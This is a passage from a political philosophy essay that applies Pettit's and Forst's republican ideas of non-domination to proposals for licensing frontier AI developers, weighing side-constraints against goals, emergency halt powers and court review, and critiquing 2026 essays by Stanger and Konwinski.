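Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, replies that respect can be a very robust good, which people provide only if they would keep providing it across a wide range of circumstances. An official who leaves the witness alone while he has no use for her, but locks her up as soon as he does, never respected her. Anyone who values respect in this sense will act much like someone who believes in a right to it. Pettit admits that a good might still give way to other goods, but he doesn't see this as a problem because rights may give way too. If killing one person were the only way to save millions, we might override the demand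 to respect that person's life, whether we called it a good or a right. Pettit borrows Nozick's phrase "catastrophic moral horror" for such a case.

The point about catastrophes counts against anyone who allows an exception for them, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. Two people could agree that saving millions of lives would justify a killing and still disagree about whether the freedom of five workers justifies detaining one witness.

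Robustness doesn't settle them either. It specifies what the official must do to respect the witness, but not whether he may stop respecting her in order to secure equally robust respect for five workers whose landlord gives them none. If respect is a good to promote, respect for five people seems to be more of it than respect for one. Pettit convincingly answers the charge that consequentialists must undervalue respect, but his answer doesn't guarantee respect for each individual.

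Pettit also thinks that he and Forst disagree only about how to use the word "arbitrary". Forst uses it for power that lacks adequate justification, and Pettit uses it for power that depends on its holder's will. They agree that the second kind of power is unjustifiable because it puts its holder in charge of other people.

In a dispute about licensing, the choice between Pettit's and Forst's definitions of non-domination affects what you have to find out. Under Pettit's, you ask whether the courts can really overrule the commissioners. Under Forst's, you must also ask whether anyone can justify the rule to the developers it restricts, which depends partly on how dangerous their models are. An objector who relies on Forst therefore can't tell legislators to ignore evidence about danger.

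Pettit suspects that he and Forst disagree more deeply about democracy. He thinks democracies should choose arrangements for the protection they will give people, whereas Forst may think that being chosen democratically is what makes an arrangement protective. If a legislature voted fairly for a licensing law that left three companies in control of everyone else, Pettit could say the law had failed because it didn't protect people. On the view he attributes to Forst, critics would look first for a fault in how the decision was made.

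### The risk of condemning every state

Kant offers another argument for treating non-domination as a constraint. In *Does the Kantian State Dominate?*, Gregory (2023) describes Kant's innate right to freedom as a right to independence from the arbitrary will of another. Without a state, people dominate one another, because each enforces his own judgement of who owes what to whom. A Kantian can conclude that people need a common legal order, and that the state may not then treat them as a master would.

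Critics of Kantians and republicans reply that domination is unavoidable, because the state can always intervene in its citizens' lives and a majority could always form against any one of them. If the critics are right, someone who treats non-domination as a goal can still look for the state that dominates people least. But a strict constraint, under which nobody may ever dominate anyone, would make every state impermissible. It would then give us no more reason to object to a state's licensing authority than to its traffic police.

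Pettit can answer the worry about majorities the same way he answers the one about crowds of strangers. In his example of a café full of hostile racists, they dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in ordering the newcomer out. They don't if each would be glad to join in but has no idea that the others would too.

That answer doesn't work for the state, which is already organised. Pettit relies instead on citizens jointly controlling what the state does. But no state is under perfect control, so anyone who wants a workable constraint has to say how much control is enough. Whether the Authority breaks the constraint then becomes a matter of degree, and two people who accept the constraint may reasonably disagree about it.

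### Saenz and McBride on Pettit's consequentialism

Saenz tries to show that republicans' existing beliefs commit them to constraints. Pettit allowed that repulsive results would count against his ideal, but she objects that he never says which means are off limits or why. She also thinks his appeal to reflective equilibrium begs the question, since he gives no argument that a state maximising non-domination would avoid repulsive acts. In her view, he could supply one only by adopting liberal principles that no greater goal may override, which would mean abandoning consequentialism.

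She is right that Pettit gives no list of forbidden means. But a state can limit its methods without accepting a constraint against domination. It could rule out torture and punishing the innocent, and otherwise reduce domination as far as possible. These limits forbid particular acts that nearly everyone finds repulsive. Hardly anyone would be repelled by an office turning down a company's application, even unfairly, so revulsion is weak grounds for opposing licensing.

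Saenz also argues that consequentialists can only make domination improbable, whereas freedom as Pettit describes it requires arbitrary interference to be inaccessible. Pettit himself drew that distinction in *Republicanism*. Saenz concludes that only a theory built on constraints can truly protect each citizen.

The case for treating non-domination as a constraint confuses what republicans value with how they should respond to it. A state can aim to make as many people as possible secure against arbitrary power, and it would do this by building courts rather than by hoping for kindly officials. A constraint alone doesn't make anyone secure, because it is a moral rule, and an official who accepts it may later reject it.

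A better argument, close to hers, extends the case of the sheriff who can frame people at will. If officials may dominate anyone whenever that seems to reduce total domination, they already dominate everyone, including the witness. This is a strong reason to limit officials' discretion. But someone who treats non-domination as a goal can also accept this argument and adopt fixed rules because of their effects.

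Saenz also worries about paternalism. In 1997 Pettit held that interference wasn't arbitrary if it had to track the relevant interests of the people affected. Saenz fears that this would let a government ban fizzy drinks for its citizens' good, or let colonisers impose a religion on people they had convinced it would save them. An Authority could likewise claim that it refused licences in everyone's interest. However, McBride explains that Pettit now asks whether people control the interference, and doesn't think it is enough for the interference to serve their interests. Commissioners who answered to nobody would dominate developers even if they tracked everyone's interests perfectly. Pettit can therefore meet this worry without a side-constraint.

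McBride is friendlier to Pettit, but he too wants to separate the ideal of non-domination from consequentialism. In *Just Freedom*, Pettit says that a proposal can command support only if it is compatible with the principle that nobody is special and everyone counts as an equal. McBride thinks this requirement already works as an "absolute constraint" on policy, much as it would in a Kantian theory. He also wonders what promoting freedom amounts to, since Pettit isn't committed to measuring gains in freedom and relies on the eyeball test, which Kantians could use just as well.

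McBride's constraint concerns equality. It would clearly forbid a licensing law that exempted the minister's friends, but it is less clear whether it protects the witness. The official might say that he would detain anyone in her position, including himself, and that he has counted her as exactly one person among six. Anyone who thinks that treating people as equals still rules out detaining her has to explain why, and the explanation will probably resemble Nozick's or Forst's.

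Dropping consequentialism could even make licensing harder to oppose. McBride suggests that contractualists, who look for principles that people could justify to one another, might treat freedom from domination as one important good among several. Legislators could then weigh it against health or wealth. They would also have to consider unfairness that involves no domination. For example, small developers kept out by application fees may have a just complaint even though nobody can interfere with them at will.

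The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky accused Pettit of ignoring the separateness of persons, a charge usually made against utilitarians. McBride replies that Pettit wants to maximise the freedom of distinct individuals, whereas utilitarians maximise a sum of utility. This reply is inadequate, because utility also belongs to distinct individuals, and it leaves open whether the state may trade the witness's freedom for other people's. Pettit's recent demand for adequate security for each person helps her more, but it gives no basis for choosing between her and five farm workers who are no more secure than she would be in detention.

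Southwood (2015) suggests in *Republican Justice* that Pettit's own eyeball test may lead away from republicanism. Being able to look others in the eye resembles the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that we must respect one another's authority to make claims, which Darwall thinks leads to contractualism. A contractualist would ask for laws to which no citizen could reasonably object. Pettit could reply, Southwood adds, that he wants a theory a government can use in its everyday decisions, and that contractualism may describe justice correctly without being able to guide those decisions. A commissioner with ninety days to decide can find out whether an applicant has a real right of appeal far more easily than she can work out whether any reasonable person could reject the principle behind her decision.

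### What a constraint would forbid

None of these arguments proves that non-domination is a side-constraint, though Nozick's and Forst's give a respectable reason to believe it. Someone who believes it still has to show that licensing violates the constraint, which happens only if the licensing authority's power is uncontrolled.

The discretionary Authority violates the constraint, but the legislature can respond by turning it into the bound Authority. The objector must then show that the new controls don't work. She might succeed if, for example, the commissioners could refuse a licence based on classified tests that the judge isn't allowed to see, because the right of appeal would then give applicants little protection. The constraint would forbid such refusals, but would still let the Authority refuse licences based on tests that applicants could challenge.

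In practice, a non-domination constraint will more often require a better licensing law than forbid licensing altogether. It would forbid licensing only if every workable design left somebody with uncontrolled power. The objector would need evidence about courts, budgets and official secrecy to show that.

Republicans sometimes use the word "side-constraint" more loosely than Nozick does. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, derive several side-constraints from the aim of minimising domination. One is that a state fighting private domination must not expand its own arbitrary power so far that it introduces more domination than it removes. This rule is sensible, but it requires a comparison, so a licensing law that freed five people by dominating one could satisfy it and still violate a constraint of Nozick's kind.

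Lovett and Whitfield also describe republicans who treat non-domination as absolute, meaning that other principles count only where they don't conflict with it. Such a republican would refuse to trade freedom for economic growth, but might still give up one person's freedom to protect that of five others. An objector who says her principle is absolute should therefore explain which of these trades she is ruling out.

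### Domination by companies

A constraint on the state may do nothing for people whom someone else dominates. Nozick distinguished the right not to be attacked from a right to be protected, and thought the second arises only through a special arrangement, such as a contract. If we model a constraint against domination on Nozick's constraints, a legislature does nothing wrong when it declines to set up any Authority and lets three companies gain uncontrolled power over the speech and livelihoods of millions, even though the companies break the constraint, which binds them too.

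Few republicans could accept that result, but they can avoid it by combining the constraint with a duty to reduce private domination by every means that doesn't involve dominating anyone. Forst's principle already applies to social as well as political relations, so it condemns companies that set everyone else's terms without having to justify them. Mikalsen argues in *Redistribution in the Kantian State* that Kant's philosophy of right gives the state a duty to the poor, and that this duty can go beyond relieving poverty. An objector who accepts duties of this kind and rejects the Authority must also say what the state should do about the three companies instead, and a bound Authority may be one of her better options.

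It is also hard to say where the state's own conduct ends. Companies get much of their power from laws on property, contracts and incorporation. Pettit thinks that people who suffer under inadequate laws on corporate power have a complaint against the state that made those laws. A licensing authority that approved three applicants and refused thirty-seven would help to make the three powerful, even if every decision followed the published criteria and survived an appeal. A constraint that forbids the state to hold uncontrolled power wouldn't cover this, and extending it to forbid the state to bring about domination by others would also condemn much ordinary company law.

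### When the constraint gives way

Nozick left open whether side-constraints are absolute or may be violated to avert a catastrophic moral horror. The question matters for frontier AI because governments want licences partly to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a pathogen that a model helped someone make. Anyone who accepts the exception must consider the evidence about how bad such a disaster could be before objecting to licensing.

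How bad a harm must be to justify overriding the constraint presumably depends on what the state would do to prevent it. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right (crossing its boundary without suitable authorisation) from violating it (infringing it without a conclusive justification). Lightly striking somebody infringes his right over his own body, but might not violate it if the blow is necessary and sufficient to save millions of lives. It should take less to justify a light blow than a killing. Refusing a company a licence is much less serious than killing someone, though putting a whole industry under uncontrolled power is worse than a single refusal.

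In these examples, it is certain that the blow will save millions and that nothing else will, but legislators will have only estimates. If a model had a one in a hundred chance of causing a million deaths, the expected toll would be ten thousand, and Nozick's exception doesn't specify whether such a risk counts as a horror. Suspending the constraint for any chance of catastrophe would mean that it hardly ever binds, since a government can nearly always imagine a disaster, while requiring near-certainty could keep it in force until it is too late to act.

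A catastrophe need not involve deaths to justify overriding the constraint. If leaving AI unlicensed would let one company rule everybody else, civic republicans especially should call that a catastrophe. Three companies that could each close a customer's account without explanation would dominate their customers, but the harm would fall well below the threshold for overriding the constraint.

Even a real catastrophe excuses only the domination that is necessary to prevent it. If the bound Authority could stop the pathogen, the danger wouldn't justify the discretionary one. Officials might need to shut down a model within hours, before any court could hear the case, and the constraint could then give way. It would apply again once the danger had passed. Commissioners who kept the power in case they needed it again would be back in the position of a master. A legislature that respected the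 constraint would therefore make the emergency power expire after a few days and let a court review its use.

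## Finding out which outcomes an objection to licensing depends on

A critic might tell a legislative committee that her objection to the discretionary Authority does not depend on outcomes. The committee should ask which outcomes she means. She might mean that she would object however well the commissioners behaved, or however many lives they saved. She might also mean that she would object even if companies dominated people far more without licensing than with it, or even if a court could overturn any refusal. These are separate claims, and a republican is entitled to make only some of them.

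### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that the commissioners never abuse their power doesn't answer a republican objection, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave. An essay in Nonzero made such an objection in July 2026, after the US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable model off the market. The essay found no evidence that President Trump had used Mythos, an even more powerful model available to the government but not the public, to expand his political power at home, and it suggested that he might have been right to withdraw Fable. It still objected, because a president with this authority could use the most powerful AI for repression while keeping it from rival centres of power.

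A record of abuse can still be useful evidence about the checks on an authority, though a clean record is much less useful. If a commissioner denies a license to a friend's competitor and suffers no consequences, those checks are probably weak.

Safety and welfare are harder to classify. Someone whose only goal is to reduce domination must ignore a benefit that has no effect on domination, such as cheaper medicine. But she can't ignore a terrorist attack if it would lead a frightened government to rule by decree for ten years. Most republicans also value things other than non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives in every detail, but always by known and non-arbitrary rules. It contains very little domination, but hardly anyone would want to live there. An objector who accepts other values has to count safety in its own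 right.

An objector who treats non-domination as a side-constraint can disregard ordinary gains in safety, but she should say whether she makes an exception for catastrophes. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, cite Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally allowed no exception to the rule against intentionally killing an innocent person.

Treating non-domination as a goal differs from treating it as a constraint in whether the objection to licensing depends on evidence about the total amount of domination. An objector can call domination wrong in itself without committing herself to a constraint. Nozick's utilitarians of rights, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* counts as consequentialists, could also call it wrong in itself and still accept one case of domination to prevent five.

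Evidence about checks matters on either view, because power that other people effectively control isn't domination. Several American critics rely on this point. The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government must disclose what it does and the courts can review it. The Center would also consider letting Congress overrule the president. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, complains that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected speech at risk. Clear limits would presumably answer much of that complaint.

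The table shows how each kind of evidence would affect a republican objection to a body like the discretionary Authority.

| Evidence that... | Non-domination as a goal | Non-domination as a side-constraint |
|---|---|---|
| the authority never abuses its power | The objection stands | The objection stands |
| licensing makes people safer or better off | Counts only through its effect on domination, unless the objector admits other values | The objection stands, unless she allows an exception for catastrophes |
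| licensing reduces total domination | The objection fails | The objection stands |
| others effectively control the authority | The objection fails | The objection fails |

Someone who wants to minimise domination could still oppose a perfectly controlled Authority because its fees left three companies in charge of the market. This different objection would depend on evidence about the companies.

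An objector can also lose the argument over whether to pass a law and still have a fair complaint about it. Parents have much arbitrary power over their children, and few people would abolish families to end it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, children's rights were an improvement because they reduced that power. If a legislature kept the discretionary Authority only because the alternatives were worse, developers could still reasonably ask for a right of appeal.

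### Power that exists and power that might arise

The philosopher Niko Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about what could happen in some other world rather than what happens in this one. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. In a "possible-for" case, an agent already exists that could interfere with you if it chose. In a "possible-that" case, such an agent might appear, or one already in your life might gain the means to interfere.

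Pettit counts only possible-for cases as domination. In those cases, you can complain about the agent's power however unlikely the agent is to use it, and you also have more reason to worry as its use becomes more likely. In a possible-that case, you have no such complaint, but you still have reason to worry, depending on how probable the danger is. Pettit had already drawn a similar distinction in 2008, according to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*.

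Once the law setting up the discretionary Authority is in force, the commissioners can refuse anyone a licence. Developers can complain about this power even though all forty applicants have succeeded. A hypothetical company might, in five years, build a model so far ahead of its rivals that governments would depend on it and have to accept the company's terms. Nobody is under that power yet. If the chance of this happening is one in ten thousand, legislators can reasonably attend to other things, but if it is one in three, they should be alarmed.

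The Authority isn't necessarily worse just because its power is real and the company's is hypothetical. Severe domination that will probably arise may matter more than mild domination that already exists, though comparing them requires some measure of domination. The company may also hold some of the unaccountable power that Hamilton finds in AI today. That would be a possible-for case, and the company's customers would have grounds for complaint even without a takeover.

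While legislators are still debating the bill, the Authority doesn't exist, so its power is also a forecast, though an unusually safe one because passing the bill would create that power. The risk that a later government will strip the bound Authority of its checks is more like the risk of a corporate takeover, and legislators should judge it by its probability. But if a minister could already suspend appeals by decree, the power to dominate developers would exist from the start.

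Recent American practice shows how hard it can be to tell whether a power exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats these events as proof of an involuntary licensing regime. But when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the government had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that approval was required or granted, and pointed out that the president's executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

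On Pettit's account, what matters is whether officials could have stopped OpenAI if they had wanted to, and whether a court would then have blocked the officials, regardless of what the government calls the arrangement. The Fable episode is good evidence that officials could at least have forced a temporary withdrawal.

Pettit adds that an agent must know it has the means to interfere in order to dominate. An academic quoted by Fortune (2026) accused the government of turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". If no official had realised before June that export controls could take a model off the market, this kind of domination was only a possibility until then. It may have been a likely one, because somebody would eventually have found the power in the statute. Once officials had used export controls in this way, they knew they had that power.

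The philosopher Gerald Gaus tests the distinction with an ex-Soviet general who secretly keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. The general will almost certainly never fire them, and nobody else knows he has them. Gaus finds it absurd to say that everyone becomes freer when the general gives up the missiles. Lovett would avoid that conclusion by holding that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take account of one another when deciding what to do. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts the conclusion. It argues that the general does dominate people, and that his case exposes a fault in the institutions that left him unsupervised.

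This disagreement affects how safety evidence bears on licensing. Somebody who could use an unrestricted model to make and release a pathogen, without much fear of arrest, would be in a position like the general's. If the general dominates people, so does this person, and a licence that kept the capability from them would reduce domination as well as the risk of death. If Lovett is right, the licence would only make people safer, and an objector who cared only about domination could ignore that benefit. On either view, a model that malfunctions and blacks out a city dominates nobody, because only intentional interference threatens republican freedom.

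### Questions to put to an objector

The simplest way to find out what an objection depends on is to vary one fact at a time and ask whether the objector would change her mind.

- Would you withdraw this if you knew that the commissioners would never refuse a licence unfairly?
- Would you withdraw it if licensing prevented an attack that would kill a million people? What about a hundred?
- Would you withdraw it if licensing halved the power of private labs?
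- Would you withdraw it if applicants could appeal to a court that saw all the evidence and often ruled against the commissioners?
- Would you object as strongly if a private company held the same power?
- Would you object to a well-controlled authority that turned down half its applicants?

Someone who answers yes to the first question cares about interference and isn't making a republican objection. The question about private labs separates people who treat non-domination as a goal from those who treat it as a constraint, but a "no" can be ambiguous, because the objector may think the state would gain all the power the labs lost, so the total wouldn't fall. If she still says no when asked to suppose that the state gained much less than the labs lost, she probably treats non-domination as a constraint.

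People often refuse to answer hypothetical questions. For example, an objector might say that licensing would never halve the labs' power, because regulators always end up protecting the biggest firms. If she needs this prediction to defend her objection, the objection depends on evidence about how regulators behave, and she should be willing to consider that evidence.

Her answer to the question about a private company shows whether she objects to domination or only to the state. A libertarian may have good reasons to treat companies and the state differently, but those reasons can't come from the idea of domination, which covers both. The last question tests whether she objects to restrictions as such. If she does, it matters a great deal how many applicants the authority refuses and what they lose.

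A reader who can't question the writer of an essay can instead remove each factual claim in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. It also helps to look at which arrangements the writer would accept. For example, a critic who proposes a court of appeal implies that checks on the licensing authority would make a difference.

### A pure objection

In an invented essay, a philosopher called Ines argues that building a thinking machine is a way of thinking, and that free people don't ask permission to think. She writes that anyone who needs the approval of five commissioners is their subject, even if the commissioners always give it. She has no interest in safety studies or in how the companies behave.

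Ines says no to the first three questions. She thinks that perfect commissioners would still be masters, and that it would be wrong to put developers under a master even to save a million people or to halve the labs' power. She would object just as strongly to a company with the commissioners' powers.

The court of appeal is a harder case for her. If it would satisfy her, her objection depends on the factual claim that nobody effectively controls the commissioners, and she has offered no evidence for that. If it wouldn't, she has to explain why the commissioners are masters when Bob, who keeps Andrea's key on Andrea's instructions, is not.

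If she replies that needing a court's approval is no better than needing the commissioners', then driving tests and building permits are domination too. She can accept that, as an anarchist might, but it leaves her with no special objection to licensing AI. If she says instead that she dislikes refusals whoever controls them, that is reasonable, but it is a concern about interference rather than domination.

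Ines would do better to argue that the court couldn't control these particular commissioners, perhaps because the tests are classified or because judges would defer to experts on anything technical. To find out whether either is true, she would have to check what judges are allowed to see and how often they have overruled similar bodies. A republican objection to licensing requires this kind of evidence, though it doesn't require her to read the safety studies.

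### Two essays from 2026

Real objections are usually more mixed. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Stanger and the computer scientist Konwinski argue against centralised control of AI. They mainly criticise the power of private labs, so readers have to infer what their argument implies about licensing.

Stanger mainly objects that the same few firms train the models, own the infrastructure and rewrite the rules for using it, while the public can neither leave nor take part. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about fifty partners. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that one company decided it alone. This part of the essay doesn't depend on whether anyone abuses their power.

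Stanger's objection does depend on whether the government's power is checked. If the US government published the rules for its reviews of new models and set up an appeal, it would answer much of Stanger's criticism of those reviews. Stanger doesn't oppose every requirement of permission, and wants users of the most dangerous capabilities to prove who and where they are, much as drivers need a licence. These identity checks are meant for safety, since nobody should give an unverified stranger help with making a pathogen. This doesn't show that Stanger would accept domination for the sake of safety, because identity checks under fixed rules need not dominate anyone.

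Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test models before release, modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. One of Stanger's two reasons for thinking it would fail rests on a single case. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. This is good evidence that a company can ignore an overseer it created, but weaker evidence about a body like FINRA, which answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

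Stanger's other reason is that a model could pass every test and still leave users unable to take their data to a competitor. This is a complaint about what the proposal leaves out. A licensing authority could do some of what Stanger wants by making data portability a condition of every licence.

Much of the rest of the essay is about whether centralisation is wise and whether an alternative would work. Stanger argues that the United States can't beat China at centralising power. That is a claim about strategy, and the complaint about unaccountable firms would be no weaker if it were false. As evidence for the alternative, Stanger points to Taiwan, where trust in government rose from about 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent by 2020, according to Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister. Tang's methods may have helped, but Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled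 the first year of the pandemic unusually well.

Stanger has better evidence from 2024, when Taiwan asked 447 citizens to deliberate about fraudulent ads that used deepfakes. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points as participants weighed the drawbacks, and the government soon put some of their concerns into law. This shows that ordinary people can revise their views on a technical question and influence legislation, though supervising the release of frontier models would be much harder.

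Konwinski also has a structural complaint. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system, and it reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski's main objection is that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, rather than that it decided badly, and he adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". A republican would agree, and no evidence of the company's good behaviour could change the republican's mind.

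But most of Konwinski's other arguments rest on evidence. He warns that researchers are coming to need a few companies' permission to work at the frontier. The companies already have some of that power, and the rest is a forecast that matters only as far as it is probable. He also says that universities can't afford the billions it costs to train a frontier model. Being unable to afford something is domination only if it puts you at somebody's mercy, so he needs to show that researchers depend on these companies and have no alternative.

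Konwinski argues that open protocols led to a burst of innovation on the internet, and that AI would benefit in the same way. The internet is one case, and it is better evidence about innovation than about safety, since its early protocols did little to help anyone make weapons. On safety, he argues that medicine and aviation progressed because talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. That is true, but governments also license doctors and certify aircraft, so his examples suggest that open criticism and licensing can work together.

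Konwinski takes the risk of biological attacks seriously and rejects "openness at all costs", so he would presumably give some weight to safety even where it conflicted with access. He doesn't discuss government licences. A licence that only the largest labs could afford would add another gatekeeper to those he already complains about. A licence that required labs to let independent researchers study their models would weaken the labs' control over who works at the frontier. His argument counts against the expensive licence and for the one with access conditions, so a legislator would need to know who could afford a proposed licence and what access it would guarantee.

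## Deciding whether a promoter of non-domination can adopt fixed rules

A legislator who treats non-domination as a goal has to follow the evidence, which may change every few months. Suppose a country has set up the bound Authority, with its published criteria and right of appeal, and the government now proposes an emergency power. It would let the commissioners halt any training run at once, for as long as they thought necessary, without a hearing or court review.

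Ruth, a member of the legislature, shares Pettit's goal and dislikes the bill. In March an analyst tells her that one company will soon have a model good enough to let it dominate its customers, so the halt power would reduce domination overall. In May two rivals catch up and he changes his mind. In July both rivals go bankrupt and he returns to his first view. Ruth wants an objection to the bill that holds through such changes in the market.

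If her objection is independent of single cases, she doesn't have to recalculate each time the commissioners want to stop somebody's run. If it is independent of totals, she can keep it even after the analyst has proved that the commissioners' power reduces domination overall. If it were independent of all evidence, she could keep it even after learning that the courts firmly controlled the commissioners. No republican should want an objection like that, because power under effective control isn't domination.

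Ruth can't simply adopt a side-constraint, because she agrees with Pettit about the goal. In *Political realism meets civic republicanism*, Pettit (2017) gives a practical reason for preferring what he calls a target. A theory that only lays down principles for everyone to follow is little help in a society where, for example, many rich people ignore them. A target lets us rank imperfect societies, including those with corrupt officials, by how well they do. Ruth therefore has to derive her fixed rule from the target, which she could try in at least four ways.

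### Promising not to calculate

Consequentialists distinguish the standard for judging a choice from the method of making it. In the nineteenth century the jurist John Austin pointed out that no sound utilitarian had ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in mind. Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan developed this thought in *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), arguing that an agent can lose some goods by calculating whether to produce them, so anyone who wants those goods has to restrict her calculations.

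Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, gives the example of a friend who asks you to help her move to a new flat. If you first work out whether helping would make the world better, you may still help, but you haven't acted as a friend. You act as a friend if you help because she is the one who needs it, and if you would also have helped on a less convenient day. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, applies the same reasoning to respect.

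Pettit had already applied the idea to rights in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988). Someone who wants people to have the security that rights provide can't reconsider those rights whenever violating one looks useful, because rights that are open to such reconsideration provide no security.

Fixed rules seem to suit the goal of non-domination well, because officials who are free to dominate people whenever their calculations favour it already dominate them. Ruth can therefore argue for a fixed rule against open-ended halts while still treating non-domination as a goal.

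But the bill's supporters can use the same reasoning. If power matters even when nobody uses it, a company that the commissioners can stop has less power over its customers from the day the bill passes. Ruth has found an ongoing harm that the analyst might miss if he counted only actual halts, but she hasn't shown that it outweighs the ongoing benefit.

A state also can't bind itself just by making a resolution. You can be a good friend simply by having the right disposition, but Pettit thinks that some goods may also require law. Ownership is one, since you don't own a bicycle that I am merely inclined to let you keep. He suggests that republicans think of freedom in a similar way. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit discusses Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. Like the kindly master, Torvald would still dominate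 her even if he regretted having that power. Commissioners who resolve to halt runs only in real emergencies are in the same position unless somebody else can hold them to it.

Pettit thinks a friend should help without further thought but stay alert for red flags, such as a request to move a body instead of furniture. This works well between friends, but a state that may drop its rule whenever it sees a red flag keeps the power that the rule was supposed to remove.

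Legislators can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as a red flag and letting someone other than the commissioners judge whether there is one. A revised bill might allow a halt only when a model has failed a published safety test, and make the halt lapse after five days unless a court extends it.

Ruth wanted to avoid relying on evidence about the effects of halts, but she can't choose between a five-day halt, an open-ended halt and no halt without predicting how each would work. She needs to know whether dangerous runs often take more than five days to deal with, and whether courts tend to extend such orders automatically.

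Thomas Nagel notes in *Types of Intuition*, in the London Review of Books, that people can defend strict legal protections of the individual, more or less plausibly, by appealing to long-term costs and benefits. But he thinks these protections strike us as boundaries that come before any such argument. Ruth could ask whether she would keep her rule if the long-term argument for it failed. If she would, she believes in a side-constraint.

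Once Ruth binds herself to a rule, her objection no longer depends on single cases. She can also ignore the analyst's bulletins for a while, perhaps reviewing the rule every five years instead of every two months. But she chose the rule by comparing totals, so a large and lasting change in them should make her reconsider. Her argument doesn't count against licensing itself, because a state that grants licences on fixed, published criteria binds itself the way she recommends.

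### Controlling the state

Ruth might do better to object to the state's own power, which Pettit treats separately from how much private domination the state prevents. She can check the bill for each of the three powers he thinks would make a state a master.

Corralling power is the power to keep people inside the state's borders. Pettit grants that everybody now has to live under some state, and he doesn't blame any particular state for that. The halt power doesn't stop anyone from leaving, though a clause forbidding engineers to move abroad while the commissioners investigated their employer would.

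The original bill gives the commissioners a good deal of discriminatory power, because they could halt one company's run and ignore an identical run at another. The traditional remedy is the rule of law. Laws should be general and fairly stable, people should be able to understand and follow them, and different agencies should interpret them the same way.

Discretionary power can remain even when the law treats everyone alike. Suppose the commissioners had to treat all developers alike but could halt every training run above whatever size they chose. All developers would then depend on the commissioners' will, even though none could complain of favouritism.

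Pettit judges whether citizens have enough control over these powers by his tough-luck test, which is whether the people who lose from a decision have good reason to put it down to bad luck. Suppose the commissioners halt a run by Lin, a small developer. Under the revised bill, her model has failed a published test, a judge can see the results, and a large rival with the same results would have had to stop too. Lin may be angry and want the test changed, but she has good reason to think that nobody stopped her out of ill will. Under the original bill she has no such reason, so the commissioners' power would fail Pettit's test even if they were right about the danger.

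Lin's own opinion doesn't settle the matter, since she may be mistaken about why she lost. Pettit doesn't require the commissioners to have pure motives either. Even if one of them has loathed Lin for years, the decision can still pass the test if the system, working properly, would have produced it anyway. So to apply the test, Ruth has to know what would have happened without the hostile commissioner. That will be hard to find out if the safety tests are secret.

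When the commissioners let a run continue, the people who feared the model lose, and they, like a developer whose run is halted, should have reason to call the decision tough luck. They wouldn't have much reason to if the commissioners were all hoping for jobs with the developer. An objector who applies Pettit's test only to halts overlooks these people.

Ruth should also judge the controls by how they work rather than how familiar they look. Pettit compares two countries. In the first, everyone can vote, but a rich elite has special influence through campaign finance. The second picks its controllers at random every two years or so. He thinks the second would probably do better at giving people equal access to influence, even though the first looks much more like a perfect democracy. Similarly, a panel of randomly chosen citizens who saw all the evidence might control the commissioners better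 than a court that saw only a summary.

Thomas Simpson and Kolodny argue that any group able to check the state could also dominate each citizen. If so, a public strong enough to control the commissioners could become Lin's new master. Pettit answers that the people as a whole are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, such as plans for voting and for challenging the government, rather than a corporate body that can make whatever new plan it likes. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

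Kolodny objects that the people could stop checking the state and let it do the harm for them. Pettit replies that people who have a plan for checking the state don't necessarily have one for ceasing to check it. That may be true in normal times, but an emergency law can come close to being a plan for ceasing. Under the original bill, everyone would know in advance how to act against a developer without the courts, so a majority that disliked Lin would no longer have to invent a way to do it.

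*Domination and enforcement* raises a more basic doubt about control. In a stateless society of perfectly decent people, everyone would still depend on the decency of others, which republicans count as domination. The paper argues that a state can't end this domination, because people's control over the powerful would still depend on the willingness of the powerful to comply. On this view, whether we should welcome a state depends on how people actually behave.

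Ruth can accept that conclusion. A judge's ruling restrains the commissioners only if they would obey it or other officials would make them, and she can look for evidence about both. If she insisted on control that didn't depend on anyone's cooperation, she would have to condemn every other law along with the bill.

Legitimacy gives Ruth a complaint that doesn't depend on totals, because freeing a company's customers doesn't give Lin any control over the commissioners, but it may not give her a veto. Pettit wrote in 2017 that progress in one kind of justice, whether social, democratic or international, would sometimes threaten another. He thought such conflicts might be fairly rare, and he doubted that anyone could say in the abstract which kind matters most. So the legislature might conceivably be right to pass a bill that Lin could still rightly complain about.

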